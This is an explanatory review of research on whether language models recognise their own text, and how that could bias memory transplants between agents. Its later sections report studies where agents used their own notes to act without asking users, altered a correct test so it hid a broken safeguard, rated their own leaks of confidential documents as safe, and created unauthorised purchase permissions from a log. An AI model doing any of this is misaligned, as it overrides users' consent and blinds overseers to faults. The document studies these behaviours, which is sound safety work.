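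In these main tests, the tested model had written the inserted text itself, under instructions to argue for a given side, so the text Opus flagged was its own output from a different prompt. To separate style from content, Wang and colleagues had four other models rephrase the insertions while keeping the arguments the same. Rephrasing multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Opus 4.5 and by 22.7 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but made no difference for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It had little consistent effect on resistance. Arguing against the model's preference raised resistance in all eight models. For Opus, it multiplied the odds of resistance by 32 but the odds of detection by only 1.7.

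Some of the detection probably reflects how the text was inserted. Text can't be inserted into Opus 4.5's hidden reasoning, so Wang and colleagues put the reasoning in the visible answer, after a tag that marks the start of a thinking block. When Opus explained why it had flagged inserted reasoning, 97% of its explanations mentioned odd structure, mainly that tag. When the inserted text was a complete earlier answer, Opus mostly cited an unfamiliar voice (69%) or a contradiction with its latest answer (50%). Citing the contradiction is a little circular, because it exists only if the model has already resisted.

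Detection also depends heavily on how the question is worded. Letting Opus reason first, or telling it what to look for, raised its balanced accuracy on earlier answers from near chance to around 70%. Under the strongest prompting, Opus detected 95% of the inserted reasoning. A warning at the start of the conversation raised both detection and resistance, but it also made Opus depart from its own unaltered earlier answers in 12% of cases instead of 1%. The standard test therefore understates what Opus can detect, but stronger prompts may make Opus suspicious when it otherwise would not have been.

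Some models that never flagged ordinary insertions did flag those written in a strange enough style. Gemma 3 27B, a small Google model, flagged 1% of insertions rewritten in capitals and 96% of those rewritten in cute internet baby talk. Good imitations almost always went undetected. When Wang and colleagues provided five of Opus's own unaltered answers as examples to copy in writing the insertions, Opus flagged 6% of the inserted reasoning and none of the inserted openings or earlier answers.

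Opus resisted inserted reasoning more often when the content was objectionable, but it was no better at detecting the insertion. In a separate set of questions on ethics and AI safety, its resistance rose to 86.8%, while its balanced detection accuracy fell to 52.7%. When it changed course, it almost never described the text as someone else's. More often it treated the insertion as its own mistake, for example by remarking that its first response had been "overthinking it".

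### Agent transcripts and false cues

Wang and colleagues also tested longer records of agents at work. They showed models 500 synthetic transcripts in which an agent does something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research, and presented these as the models' own past actions. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of them when asked. This is the highest figure from the agentic tests, but it has no control, because they had no transcripts in which Opus itself had behaved that badly and could not check whether it would have disowned those too.

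Six models worked on the same 50 software tasks, and Wang and colleagues then asked models whether they had produced the recorded work. Claude Opus 4.6 answered no for nearly every run, including most of its own successful ones. Without its own runs as a control, its answers about other models' work would have looked like excellent recognition. Its balanced accuracy also depended on the wording, at 54.3% with a plain question and 86.3% with a detailed description of how insertion works. Good performance on one kind of record did not carry over to others. Opus 4.5 scored 80% on coding runs with the plain question but 52.3% on chats, while GPT-5.2 scored 41% on coding runs and 74% on chats.

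Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a coding run as their own if it had solved the task. Gemini claimed a successful run by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and explained, "I remember the whole thinking process," although it had only the transcript and no memory of the run. A claim of authorship may therefore be partly a judgment about whether the work is good enough to be the model's own, which is how Davidson and colleagues explained the results on loose text.

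Formatting can also give a false cue. When the testing software reloaded GPT-5.2's saved messages, it sometimes added a tag containing an encoded message identifier, which the tested model received but people using the software's transcript viewer could not see. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence that it had not written the messages. On chat transcripts, its attribution rate was 10% without the tags and 34% with them, though on coding runs the rate was slightly lower with the tags. Barkhordar and Thapa found a similar flaw in an early version of one of their tests, where the prompt listed the authors' names in the same order as the solutions. Most judges scored 86–99% from the order alone.

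A more controlled test gave 14 models the same 198 conversations, with one assistant turn either left alone or replaced by text from another source. Each model rated how likely it was that the turn had been replaced. Opus 4.6 did best, rating a replaced turn higher than an original one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4.1 Mini did so only 34% of the time, so it tended to rate the originals as more likely to have been replaced. The models only had to notice a change of author, not recognise their own writing, since the rest of the conversation was not theirs either. But when Wang and colleagues only asked the models to continue, fewer than 1% of the replies mentioned tampering.

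The newest models in these tests are Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The preference tests stop at Opus 4.5, probably because later Claude models reject a conversation that ends on a partly written answer, as Agno notes. Complete earlier turns don't cause this rejection. Newer models may well detect more, since the figure for Claude models on the controlled conversations rose from 52% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 80% for Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.6 also tends to disown its own work, which suggests that a more suspicious model isn't necessarily better at recognizing its own text.

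### Remembering who supplied a word

In psychology, reality monitoring is the ability to tell whether a memory came from outside or from one's own imagination. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapts a standard test of this ability for six Gemma and Llama models. The model either sees a complete word pair and must repeat the second word, or sees only the first word and must supply the second. It must then answer whether it was given the second word or produced it.

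All six models identified their own words 100% of the time when the question came straight after the pair. When Ranjan and colleagues moved the questions to the end of a block of pairs, accuracy fell to 47.6% for the models' own words and 66.4% for words from outside. The delay consisted of more text in the same conversation, so the models had not forgotten the words in the human sense.

Without feedback, the models were right about 76% of outside words and 38% of their own, which averages to 57%. Much of this difference seems to come from a tendency to answer "outside". With feedback after each answer, both figures were close to 57%, so feedback removed the tendency on average but left overall accuracy about the same. One small Gemma model reacted to feedback by swapping its answers. The models are fairly small and single words carry almost no style, so the results are weak evidence of how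 a larger model would treat a page of notes. But the test shows that a model may fail to use information about a text's source even when the conversation contains it.

### What carries over to a memory store

An agent reading a memory store usually has less information than the models in these tests. It sees one set of notes, with no other set to compare, and nobody tells it that someone else may have written them. In most studies, models shown a single text scored near chance, and they rarely mentioned tampering unprompted. A typical recipient is therefore unlikely to say that its notes came from another agent. Notes from a donor with a very distinctive persona could be an exception, since some models readily flagged extreme styles.

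A recipient may give the notes less than full weight without questioning who wrote them. Opus 4.5 rejected about a third of the inserted earlier answers that opposed its preference, and it flagged few of those it rejected. In the shipping example, a recipient that prefers cheap couriers might read ten notes in favour of North and still pick South. It is doubtful that this counts as an effect of recognition. Resistance depended mainly on conflict with the model's preferences and hardly at all on whose style the text was in, which suggests that the content caused it. Most of the resistance would then belong to the agent part of the gap described earlier, not the ownership part. Wang and colleagues caution that they can't fully separate the two from behaviour alone.

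The donor needs testing as well as the recipient, because an agent may not recognise its own notes. GPT-5 never identified its own code as its own, and Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful work. If donor and recipient are equally unsure who wrote a file, there may be no difference in perceived ownership to bias the comparison.

The content of a history can also affect whether an agent treats it as its own. A file full of punctual deliveries may seem more like the recipient's own work than a file full of late ones, because it records success. A researcher who transplants both could then find that successful histories transfer better and wrongly attribute this to what the donor learned from success. The copying procedure can also affect whether the recipient treats the history as its own, if it leaves a stray tag or an import heading in the recipient's file that wasn't in the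 donor's.

All of this is inference from related settings, in which models were asked who wrote a text, which text was better, or which of two options they preferred. None of the studies measured how much weight an agent gives a stored record when it decides what to do next.

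## How models react to unfamiliar text without reporting it

A model can respond differently to its own text than to someone else's even when it identifies the author no better than chance. Claude Opus 4.5 did something similar in tests by Wang and colleagues, though probably because of the content. Other researchers have gone beyond a model's answers and examined the probabilities it assigns to each next token and the internal states behind them.

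### Entropy and surprise

Asvin G. and Lindsey look for recognition in output entropy, $H$, which is the spread of a model's predictions, and in input surprise, $S$, which measures how improbable the latest token was according to the prediction the model had just made. Suppose the shipping agent's model has read "I chose" and gives North a probability of 0.9 and South 0.1. With natural logarithms, which give a unit called the nat:

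$$H = -(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.33$$

$$S(\text{North}) = -\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11, \qquad S(\text{South}) = -\ln 0.1 \approx 2.30$$

If the model writes the next word itself, it picks North nine times in ten, so its average surprise is 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.33. This equals the entropy of the model's prediction, as average surprise always does for text drawn from the model's own probabilities. If another author writes the word and picks South half the time, the model's average surprise is about 1.20. Text by another author can therefore change the model's average surprise even if the model represents nothing about authors.

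Surprise at one token also changes how certain the model is about the next. Asvin G. and Lindsey took a fixed context, appended a single token that the model considered more or less likely, and measured the new entropy $H'$. The relative change followed a roughly straight line:

$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a \cdot \frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

The slope $a$ was similar for Llama 3.1 70B in chats and on web pages, and for the base model, which has only learned to predict text. The intercept $\beta$ was near zero for web pages in both versions but strongly negative in chats. So in a chat, entropy falls even after a token that is exactly as surprising as expected. A model's own tokens are that surprising on average, so the model should grow more certain as it continues its own writing. The excess surprise of foreign text counteracts this effect.

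To test whether surprise causes the change in output entropy, one experiment shifted the model's internal states along the directions that encode surprise. Shifting them towards higher surprise raised output entropy, and shifting them towards lower surprise reduced it. Shifting them along the directions that encode entropy itself barely changed output entropy.

### Models reading each other's answers

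In the main comparison, five models read their own and each other's answers to open-ended questions, such as what causes earthquakes. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on the others'. The gap was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats near 70 billion. Raising $e$ to the entropy gives the number of equally likely options that would produce the same uncertainty, so a gap of 0.1 to 0.4 nats means roughly 10–50% more options per token when a model reads another model's answer. A researcher who pilots a transplant on a small model could miss an effect that a larger model would show. Whether the gap keeps growing beyond 70 billion parameters is unknown.

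The effect comes from post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Asvin G. and Lindsey tracked it through the training of OLMo-3, an open model whose developers publish a copy after each stage. Two stages were enough to produce some of it: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example dialogues, and direct preference optimisation, in which it learns to prefer the better of two given answers.

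That is odd, because neither stage trains the model on text it is currently producing. In 2025, Ackerman and Panickssery found that the chat version of Llama 3 8B could tell its own writing from human writing when asked, while the base version could not. They suggested that the chat model draws on experience with its own outputs during post-training. The OLMo-3 result doesn't fit that explanation well. Asvin G. and Lindsey tentatively propose a feedback loop in which post-training makes the model more confident about assistant-style text, so its own output contains fewer surprising tokens, and the low surprise makes it more confident still.

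### When donor and recipient share a model

Transplants often involve agents that run on the same weights under different persona prompts. In the persona experiment described earlier, entropy fell when the reader and writer had the same persona, and it fell most when both were the default assistant, the character that post-training mainly shapes. A default assistant's notes should therefore be more predictable to a default assistant than a pirate persona's notes are to that same persona.

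In a companion study, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B write one-sentence news summaries under 22 personas, from librarian to dragon. The model then read the summaries as each persona and as the default assistant, and said whether it had written each one. Each persona claimed its own summaries at least as often as any other reader did. The default assistant claimed 89% of the librarian's summaries and 5% of the pirate's.

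G. measured the default assistant's entropy on each persona's text and subtracted the persona's own entropy on that text. The larger the difference, the less often the assistant claimed the text, with a correlation of −0.81 across the 22 personas.

The same rule broke down for readers with strong personas. The pirate claimed 97% of the dragon's summaries, but the dragon claimed only 30% of the pirate's, and no measure of mere distance between two personas could produce that asymmetry. What predicted the claims of these readers was a comparison with the default assistant:

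$$\Delta H_A(g, e) = H_{\text{assistant}}(\text{text}_g) - H_e(\text{text}_g)$$

When a distinctive persona read a text, it tended to claim the text as its own if it predicted it more confidently than the default assistant did, whoever had written it. G. also tried 22 other personas as the reference for this comparison in place of the assistant. For seven of the eight most distinctive readers, the assistant was among the three best references.

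If this carries over to memory stores, exchanging the roles of donor and recipient could change the result of a transplant. A pirate agent might act on a dragon's notes as its own while the dragon did not act on the pirate's, and the researcher would find that the dragon's history "transfers" better. This prediction is rough, since a rule that chose between entropy measures based on a persona's distance from the assistant reached a correlation of only 0.47 on readers it had not been fitted to. The personas also came from prompts as short as "You are a pirate", whereas a working agent's persona prompt may run to pages and mostly concern its duties.

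Low entropy is not enough for the model to label text as its own either. The model predicted Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence very confidently because it had memorised them, but it almost never labelled them as its own. It labelled its base model's summaries as its own about as often as it did the summaries it had written. The label therefore seems closer to meaning text the model could have written, excluding famous text.

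### Comparing a text with an earlier intention

The other way a model can notice an insertion, regardless of style, is to check the inserted text against what it was about to write. It may have stored some indication of that earlier in the context. Calling this stored state an intention is shorthand for saying that it makes a particular answer likely.

Such states exist before the first word of an answer. Asvin G. and Lindsey sampled 50 answers to each of eight vague requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. The base model's answers covered many topics, while the post-trained model repeated a few. Prefilled openings such as the one about haggis raised the post-trained model's entropy but lowered the base model's, perhaps because the base model had not settled on a topic and the prefill narrowed its options.

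To test whether the model uses these states when asked about a prefill, they edited the states directly. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, and uses them to process later tokens. Patching replaces some of these with keys and values from another run. They told Llama 3.1 70B that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its answer, then had it answer and judge whether the start was its own.

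In one version, the model received the vague request about food and a prefilled opening about haggis. Across five such topics, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" ranged from 0.56 to 0.99. The researchers then overwrote the stored results for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis, leaving the answer itself unchanged. The probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth, chemical elements.

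Conversely, when the model had chosen its own topic, patching in the request for haggis made it report a prefill that had never happened. This worked for each of the eight topics with at least one choice of timing.

Two further results distinguish this route from surprise. The patch still flipped the verdict when applied after the answer was finished, just as the model began to examine it, so the model makes the comparison when the question requires it. The part of the patch's effect that lies along the directions encoding entropy and surprise did not change the verdict on its own, while the remaining part alone reproduced the whole effect.

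Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, had already obtained a similar result with Claude models by a different method. A model read a sentence and had to say the word that came to mind, but Lindsey forced the response to be a random word, such as "bread". When asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. Lindsey then repeated the trial, but added a pattern that represents bread to the model's internal states while it read the sentence, before the forced word. The model then said more often that it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason.

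Adding the pattern for an unrelated word did less, and adding the right pattern after the forced word did not have a similar effect. So the model's answer depended on what its states had contained before the word appeared. Lindsey found the strongest effect in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and a weaker one in many of the other models. Like the patching experiment, this shows that a model can be made to accept text it did not produce.

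### Signals that do not reach the answer

A model can contain information about its earlier states without that information changing its answer. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a concept to the internal states of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during the first exchange of a conversation, removed it, and then asked the model whether anything had been injected. The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so someone reading only the answers would have concluded that the model noticed nothing.

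They then read off the answer the model would have given at each of its 64 layers, the successive stages of its computation. Around layer 60 an injection pushed "yes" close to 100%, and the last two or three layers suppressed it again. When the prompt explained how a model might access its earlier states, much more of the signal reached the output, with "yes" at 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. The same prompt lowered the accuracy of a larger Llama model from 75.2% to 37.9%, so it is not a general remedy. Injected concepts are also a stranger disturbance than notes written by someone else.

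Zhou and colleagues found that asking three small models about a text's authorship changed how their internal states were arranged. In Qwen, the question made the states for its own text more distinct from those for all other text, but made the states for human and ChatGPT text less distinct from each other. The researchers built a classifier from these states and used it to correct each model's answers. Average accuracy on single texts rose from 39% to 83% for Qwen, but only from 49% to 66% for Llama.

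Models show a similar gap between what they detect and what they report when judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested six open models on German texts before and after post-training. Simple classifiers could distinguish human from AI text using the models' internal states, but the models' answers did not reflect this difference, and on average post-training made the answers worse. In a pilot study, Opus 4.6 identified at most 14% of its own chat messages as AI-written. Yet when an AI message was paired with a human one, its confidence that the text was AI-written was higher for the AI message in 69–90% of pairs, depending on the prompt.

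Laubrock suggests that post-training may sharpen a model's recognition of its own text while distorting its judgement of AI text in general. This would reconcile the result with the OLMo-3 stages, though nobody seems to have tested both in the same models. A classifier's success is also limited evidence, because a classifier can often extract information from a model's states that the model never uses.

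### What a new session removes

An agent can compare a note with its earlier intention only if it still has the context in which it wrote the note. In a new session that holds only the note, neither agent A nor a recipient has stored states from the writing to check it against. This suggests that the comparison should contribute little to the gap between donor and recipient when both work from a memory store alone. It could contribute a good deal if the researcher tests the donor with its old conversation still open.

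A model computes surprise afresh whenever it reads, so surprise does not depend on stored intentions. A new session should therefore weaken recognition based on stored intentions but leave recognition based on surprise intact. However, surprise may still become a much poorer guide to authorship once the original context is gone.

Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, provide a fairly direct check. They had four models of up to 8 billion parameters summarise BBC news articles, and then tried to tell these summaries from the human-written ones by perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. A score of 50% is chance:

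| Model | Perplexity, with original prompt | Perplexity, without prompt | Trained classifier on internal states, without prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 99.7% | 32.3% | 99.99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.2% | 47.9% | 99.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.4% | 47.5% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 97.1% | 52.3% | 98.6% |

With the article and instruction in context, a model's own summary was almost always less surprising to it than the human one. Without them, surprise did not distinguish the two for the Llama models and was misleading for Ministral, which predicted the human summaries better. Ardoin and colleagues suspect that some of the human summaries were in Ministral's training data. The models' internal states still separated the two nearly perfectly.

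A model's surprise at a text can therefore still be measured in a new session, but it may not indicate who wrote the notes. An agent's memory store probably falls between the two conditions, since the persona prompt, the current task and earlier entries all help to predict what a note will contain. A transplant between unlike agents changes these same things. The summaries were also compared with human-written ones, whereas a donor's notes usually come from a model.

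The length of the text also matters, because a model can adapt to an unfamiliar voice as it reads. G. had Llama 3.1 70B answer a question as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, then measured its surprise at those answers under a plain assistant prompt. Over the first 20 tokens, that surprise was two to three times as high as under the matching persona prompt, but by token 80 much of the difference had gone. A recipient might adapt in the same way to a long file of notes in one style, in which case the foreign style would matter most in a short file or near the top of a long one.

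The text before the notes may matter as much as the notes. In another test, G. shifted the model's internal states along a direction linked to upcoming entropy while it judged who had written a summary. Shifting the states only on the text before the summary raised the share of human-written summaries the model claimed as its own from 16% to 71%. Shifting them only on the summary never made the model claim human text. This also suggests that entropy-related states influence explicit judgements about loose text, even though the verdict on a prefilled opening did not depend on them. Notes in a memory store are more like loose text than like a prefilled opening.

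### From higher entropy to a weaker history

The link between entropy and how much weight a model gives a record is still an inference. Asvin G. and Lindsey got their entropy results from simple questions, mostly with Llama 3.1 70B and other models well behind the current frontier. They did not test memory stores or agents, whose contexts mix the model's own words with files and tool results. They say they don't know how recognition behaves when a model's own text alternates with other text.

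If a donor's notes raise a recipient's entropy, higher entropy at the moment of choice could make the choice less decisive even if the recipient doesn't discount the notes. Suppose a donor picks North in 90 of 100 trials. A recipient that gave the notes full weight, but whose log-odds for North were half the donor's, would pick it in 75. The researcher would see a weaker effect of the history even though the recipient had not discounted it.

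The two explanations predict different results in other cases. If agents with an empty store pick North for an order in 20 of 100 trials, and the donor, with its notes, picks it in 45, a recipient that discounts the notes should pick North less often than the donor, moving back towards 20. One that is merely less decisive should move towards 50, picking North slightly more often than the donor.

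## How placement and labels affect whether a record is treated as the agent's own

A text's placement and labels, as well as its wording, give a model clues about who wrote it. The line "Urgent order: chose North, arrived on time" can reach the shipping agent as one of its own earlier turns, a note in its memory, a document from a user, or a log entry with an author's name on it. Each suggests a different author.

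When text appears in the model's own turn, its position alone suggests that the model wrote it. A memory note has a heading that labels it as the agent's own, but it appears where outside text normally goes, so its label and position conflict. A document that a user pastes in has neither a label nor a position that suggests the model wrote it. A log entry lists its author, but the name may be wrong, and the model can check it only against the entry's text.

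A transplant often changes where a record appears as well as which agent reads it. If the donor's old conversation is still open, the donor sees its past choices in its own turns, while the recipient reads about them under a heading in a user message. This difference in placement could make the two agents behave differently even if the recipient never reacted to the donor's writing style.

### Rating an action in one's own turn

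*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured how placement affects a model's judgement. Ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rated how correct or risky an action was, mostly on a scale from 0 to 10. Many of the actions were code patches, and others came from simulated office work, such as forwarding a confidential document.

Khullar and colleagues presented the same action in different formats. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message at the start of a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, it appeared in the model's own turn, and the next user message asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single response. The researchers also varied whether the rating model or another source had produced the action.

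Models generally gave more favourable ratings to actions in their own turns. The clearest results come from patches for real software faults, because tests could show whether each patch worked. Khullar and colleagues report the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. When models rated their own patches, this probability was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format.

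These figures depend only on the order of the ratings, so raising every rating by the same amount would not have lowered them. They fell because placement raised the ratings of failing patches more than those of working ones. A model might also overrate its own patch because it still holds the misconception that caused the bug, but it would then overrate the patch in the baseline too, where the ratings were almost perfect.

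The bias was strongest when the rating model had produced the action. GPT-5 gave its own patches inflated ratings, but when GPT-5's patches were placed in Claude Sonnet 4's turn, Claude's ratings still separated good from bad at 0.99. That comparison changes both the judge and whether the judge wrote the patches. But Khullar and colleagues also had models rate patches by every other model in the set and measured each judge's shift from its own baseline. The largest shifts mostly occurred when a model judged its own patches. In the coding tests, the full effect therefore required the model's own text to be in its own turn.

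Stating who wrote a patch had little effect by itself on how models rated it. Khullar and colleagues kept insecure patches in the user's message and varied only the sentence about authorship, which named the rating model, named another model or was left out. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other across these versions. Moving a model's own patch into its previous turn made the model rate the patch as much safer.

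Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leaked document at 9 or 10 in a new conversation and at 0 when the leak appeared as its own act. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

Khullar and colleagues describe these as actions the model had just generated, but for the previous-turn format, they inserted a saved copy of the model's patch into the model's turn in a new exchange. The model had not produced the text in that conversation, so its leniency came from the text and its position. This suggests that a donor would also judge a reinserted copy of its own conversation leniently.

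The evidence is less consistent for actions the model had not produced, which is the situation of the recipient in a memory transplant. In 200 computer-use scenarios written in advance, placing the action in the model's turn was enough to shift some ratings considerably. But models sometimes refused to accept that they had taken a harmful action, or substituted a safer one, and Khullar and colleagues excluded those cases. Because the model most clearly rejected the record as its own in those cases, the remaining ones may overstate how much placement leads a model to treat another's action as its own. For essays by others, the paper describes lenient shifts as more common, but its ranking lists seven of the ten models as harsher.

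Suppose a donor agent that ships parcels has chosen South three times, and two of the parcels arrived late. If the donor reads this record in its own turns, it may judge the choices leniently and pick South again. A recipient running on another model may read the same turns, judge them by its usual standard and switch to North. To the researcher, the donor would appear to be standing by its decisions. If both agents read the record in a user message, this source of difference between them should mostly disappear. This example extrapolates from ratings in short exchanges to choices over many sessions, and Khullar and colleagues did not test long agentic work.

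### Seeing one's first answer

The experiment by Kumaran and colleagues described earlier let a model revise a decision instead of rating it. Gemma 3 12B kept its first answer far more often when that answer was visible. The answer appeared in Gemma's own turn, and the next user message called it "your original answer", so both position and label presented it as Gemma's.

Hiding the answer visibly altered Gemma's turn, and the user's message drew attention to the change. That alone might make a model less settled on its answer, which would exaggerate the effect of seeing the answer. Kumaran and colleagues also found the same pattern in two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, on a harder version of the questions.

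The models did not hold to their answers under every kind of pressure. Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's confidence with that of an ideal reasoner. Suppose a model is 75% sure of answer b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks a. The probability that b is correct should fall to

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.30}{0.75 \times 0.30 + 0.25 \times 0.70} \approx 0.56,$$

so the model should keep b, with less confidence. Gemma gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice, in a way that departed from this rule. A visible answer made it stubborn, while contradiction made it yield too easily. In a transplant, the gap between donor and recipient could therefore depend on whether the test order includes an argument for the other courier.

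Attributing the visible answer to another model removed Gemma's tendency to stick with it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* also found that labels shifted the scores of identical texts. In the tests by Khullar and colleagues, however, a statement of authorship had little effect. The amount of text may partly explain the disagreement. A one-letter answer has no style, so the model can judge authorship only from the label and position, but a code patch contains much other evidence. Or perhaps a label can cancel the ownership that a position suggests but can't easily create it for text in a user's message. The existing results fit either explanation.

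### An essay the model was told it chose

Researchers can test whether choice matters by varying it. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method for this from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people are thought to feel when their actions and attitudes conflict. People who write an essay against their own view often move towards the essay's position afterwards, especially if they believe they freely chose to write it.

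GPT-4o wrote a positive or negative essay about Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution. It was then told to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge when answering four questions about Putin on seven-point scales. In the first study, its ratings shifted strongly toward the essay's view of Putin. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025), GPT rated Putin's overall leadership 1.5 points higher after a positive essay than after a negative one.

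The second study used 900 runs and varied the request. Half of the prompts ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay. The others told it that it could "freely choose" but added that the researchers already had more essays of one kind and would find the other more useful. Subtracting the matching control group from each average gives these shifts, in standard deviations of the ratings:

| Essay | Told it could choose | Ordered |
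|---|---|---|
| Positive | +1.24 | +0.95 |
| Negative | −1.09 | −0.81 |

The ordered essays produced about three quarters of the total gap between the positive and negative conditions. Lehr and colleagues accept that simply having a favourable or unfavourable text in the context may cause some of the shift, but they argue that this can't explain the extra shift after a choice. To check whether GPT-4o had written more persuasive essays when it could choose, they had Claude 3.5 rate 600 essays for quality and how positive they were about Putin. Adjusting for those ratings did not noticeably reduce the effect of choice.

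GPT-4o wrote different essays under the two instructions, and that adjustment only covers the differences Claude's ratings captured. A cleaner test would keep one essay and swap the request that came before it. Even then, the result would not be the effect of having chosen, which is what a transplant is meant to detect, because the choice was a sentence in the prompt that any recipient of the whole conversation would also read. In the notation used earlier, the extra shift belongs to $m$, the content of the record, and might also belong partly to $o$ if an invitation to choose makes the essay look more like the model's own opinion.

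A memory store can easily lose a statement that the agent was free to choose. "Chose North" and "used North because the manager insisted" may describe the same order, but an agent might give the first more weight as evidence of its preferences. If the donor's open conversation includes that statement and the transplanted notes omit it, the omission could explain the recipient's weaker response.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, rejected the comparison with people. They wrote that "The context window is a fact, not a rival hypothesis", since every response of a language model depends on its context. They also repeated the first study three times, with GPT-4o writing the essay in some runs and the user's message supplying it in others. GPT-4o's ratings moved toward the essay's position in every version,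 whether the researchers used the chat interface, used the API, or put the whole exchange into a single text with author tags.

This is good evidence that a model needn't have written an essay to shift towards it. It doesn't show that authorship makes no difference, because an effect can appear in both conditions and still be larger in one. Cummins and colleagues also deny that the model meaningfully distinguishes its own text from the user's. The results on code patches make that hard to accept, since models judged identical patches differently depending on whose turn contained them. The repeated experiments also didn't manipulate choice, so they don't test the more surprising half of the original finding. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues answered that they had described a mimicry of human dissonance, not sentience, and offered new data that they believe refute the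 evidence against them.

The essay supplied by the user is the more useful case for transplants because it resembles a recipient reading a donor's argument. It changed the ratings without any act by the reader, so a recipient that adopts a donor's attitude does not necessarily treat the donor's history as its own.

### Notes and transcripts of the same events

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' notes with raw transcripts of the same sessions. An agent doing a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, asked the user to confirm. The user told it not to bother asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for later sessions.

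Liang and colleagues then gave the agent a serious task with a hidden problem in a new session, such as cancelling a care visit at which a patient was due to receive medication. The agent had no memory, its own note, or a raw transcript of the earlier session. They counted how often it went ahead without checking with the user.

In another experiment, the agent spent ten sessions repairing outdated software tests, where changing the test was the right fix. It was then given a correct test that had exposed a broken safeguard. Liang and colleagues counted how often the agent altered this test so that it no longer caught the fault.

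| Model | Serious everyday task, acted without asking: no memory / transcript / note | Broken safeguard, hid the fault: no memory / transcript / note |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% / 34% / 79% | 11% / 45% / 78% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6% / 23% / 58% | 12% / 9% / 77% |
| Sonnet 5 | 11% / 14% / 39% | 3% / 1% / 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% / 17% / 16% | 5% / 1% / 41% |
| Fable 5 | 1% / 3% / 5% | 0% / 0% / 5% |

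Notes usually had much more influence than transcripts. But for Opus 4.8 the two formats had about the same effect on everyday tasks, and Sonnet 4.6 applied a batch of supposedly reviewed decisions in about 83% of cases with either format. Fable 5's low figures on the broken safeguards are hard to interpret, because a safety filter stopped 91% of its transcript sessions and 39% of its note sessions.

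Liang and colleagues did not vary authorship, so the table does not show that agents trust what they wrote themselves. The transcript, like the other format, contained the model's own words from its own earlier session. Both arrived in a user message under the same heading, which called the contents the agent's memory. The records differed in form and in the information they kept.

Some of the difference probably arises because notes generalise. If a user said "go ahead, no need to check with me" about one deletion, the note could describe them as never wanting the agent to ask for confirmation. Liang and colleagues had a model compare 599 notes with the original instructions, and it rated 93% of the notes as broader. But breadth explains only part of the difference, since notes with a fairly narrow stated scope still led to unsafe actions in 79% of cases, against 86% for the broadest. A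 transcript is also longer and shows the trivial chore the user was discussing, which may remind the agent that the permission applied only in that setting.

A transplant could be biased if the donor keeps a transcript of its sessions and the recipient gets only the notes. If Sonnet 5 played both roles in the everyday tasks, the donor would go ahead without asking 14% of the time and the recipient 39%. The recipient would seem more attached to the history even though it had not lived through it, and this difference could hide a real tendency to discount text from another agent. However, Liang and colleagues presented the transcripts as quoted blocks. They did not test a donor with its real conversation open, where its actions would appear in its own turns.

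Changing the author of a note can also change its content. Depending on the model, 69–94% of the Claude models' notes about permission stated a standing rule, compared with 15% of GPT-5.6's. A researcher who studies authorship by replacing one model's notes with another's notes about the same events may therefore be comparing a general rule with a report of a single occasion.

### The agent's log read as permission

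A record's meaning can also change when an agent updates its notes. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, studied a memory that lists permissions, such as which employee may buy from which supplier and up to what amount. One model, the writer, updates the list as messages arrive. Another, the executor, uses only the list to decide whether to carry out a request.

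In one experiment, after each request, the software added a log line to the history recording what the executor had done, and the writer then updated the memory. In a control version, the software added notices with no relevant content just as often. After three rounds, the writers had created 171 permission records that cited only the log lines, compared with 4 in the control that cited only the notices.

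In one case, the executor received an unauthorised order for a coffee service costing 5,700 dollars and correctly passed it to a person for a decision. The log recorded this, including the buyer, supplier and amount. GLM 5.2, the writer, then added an active permission for exactly that order and cited the log line as its source, although that line recorded that the executor had declined to act.

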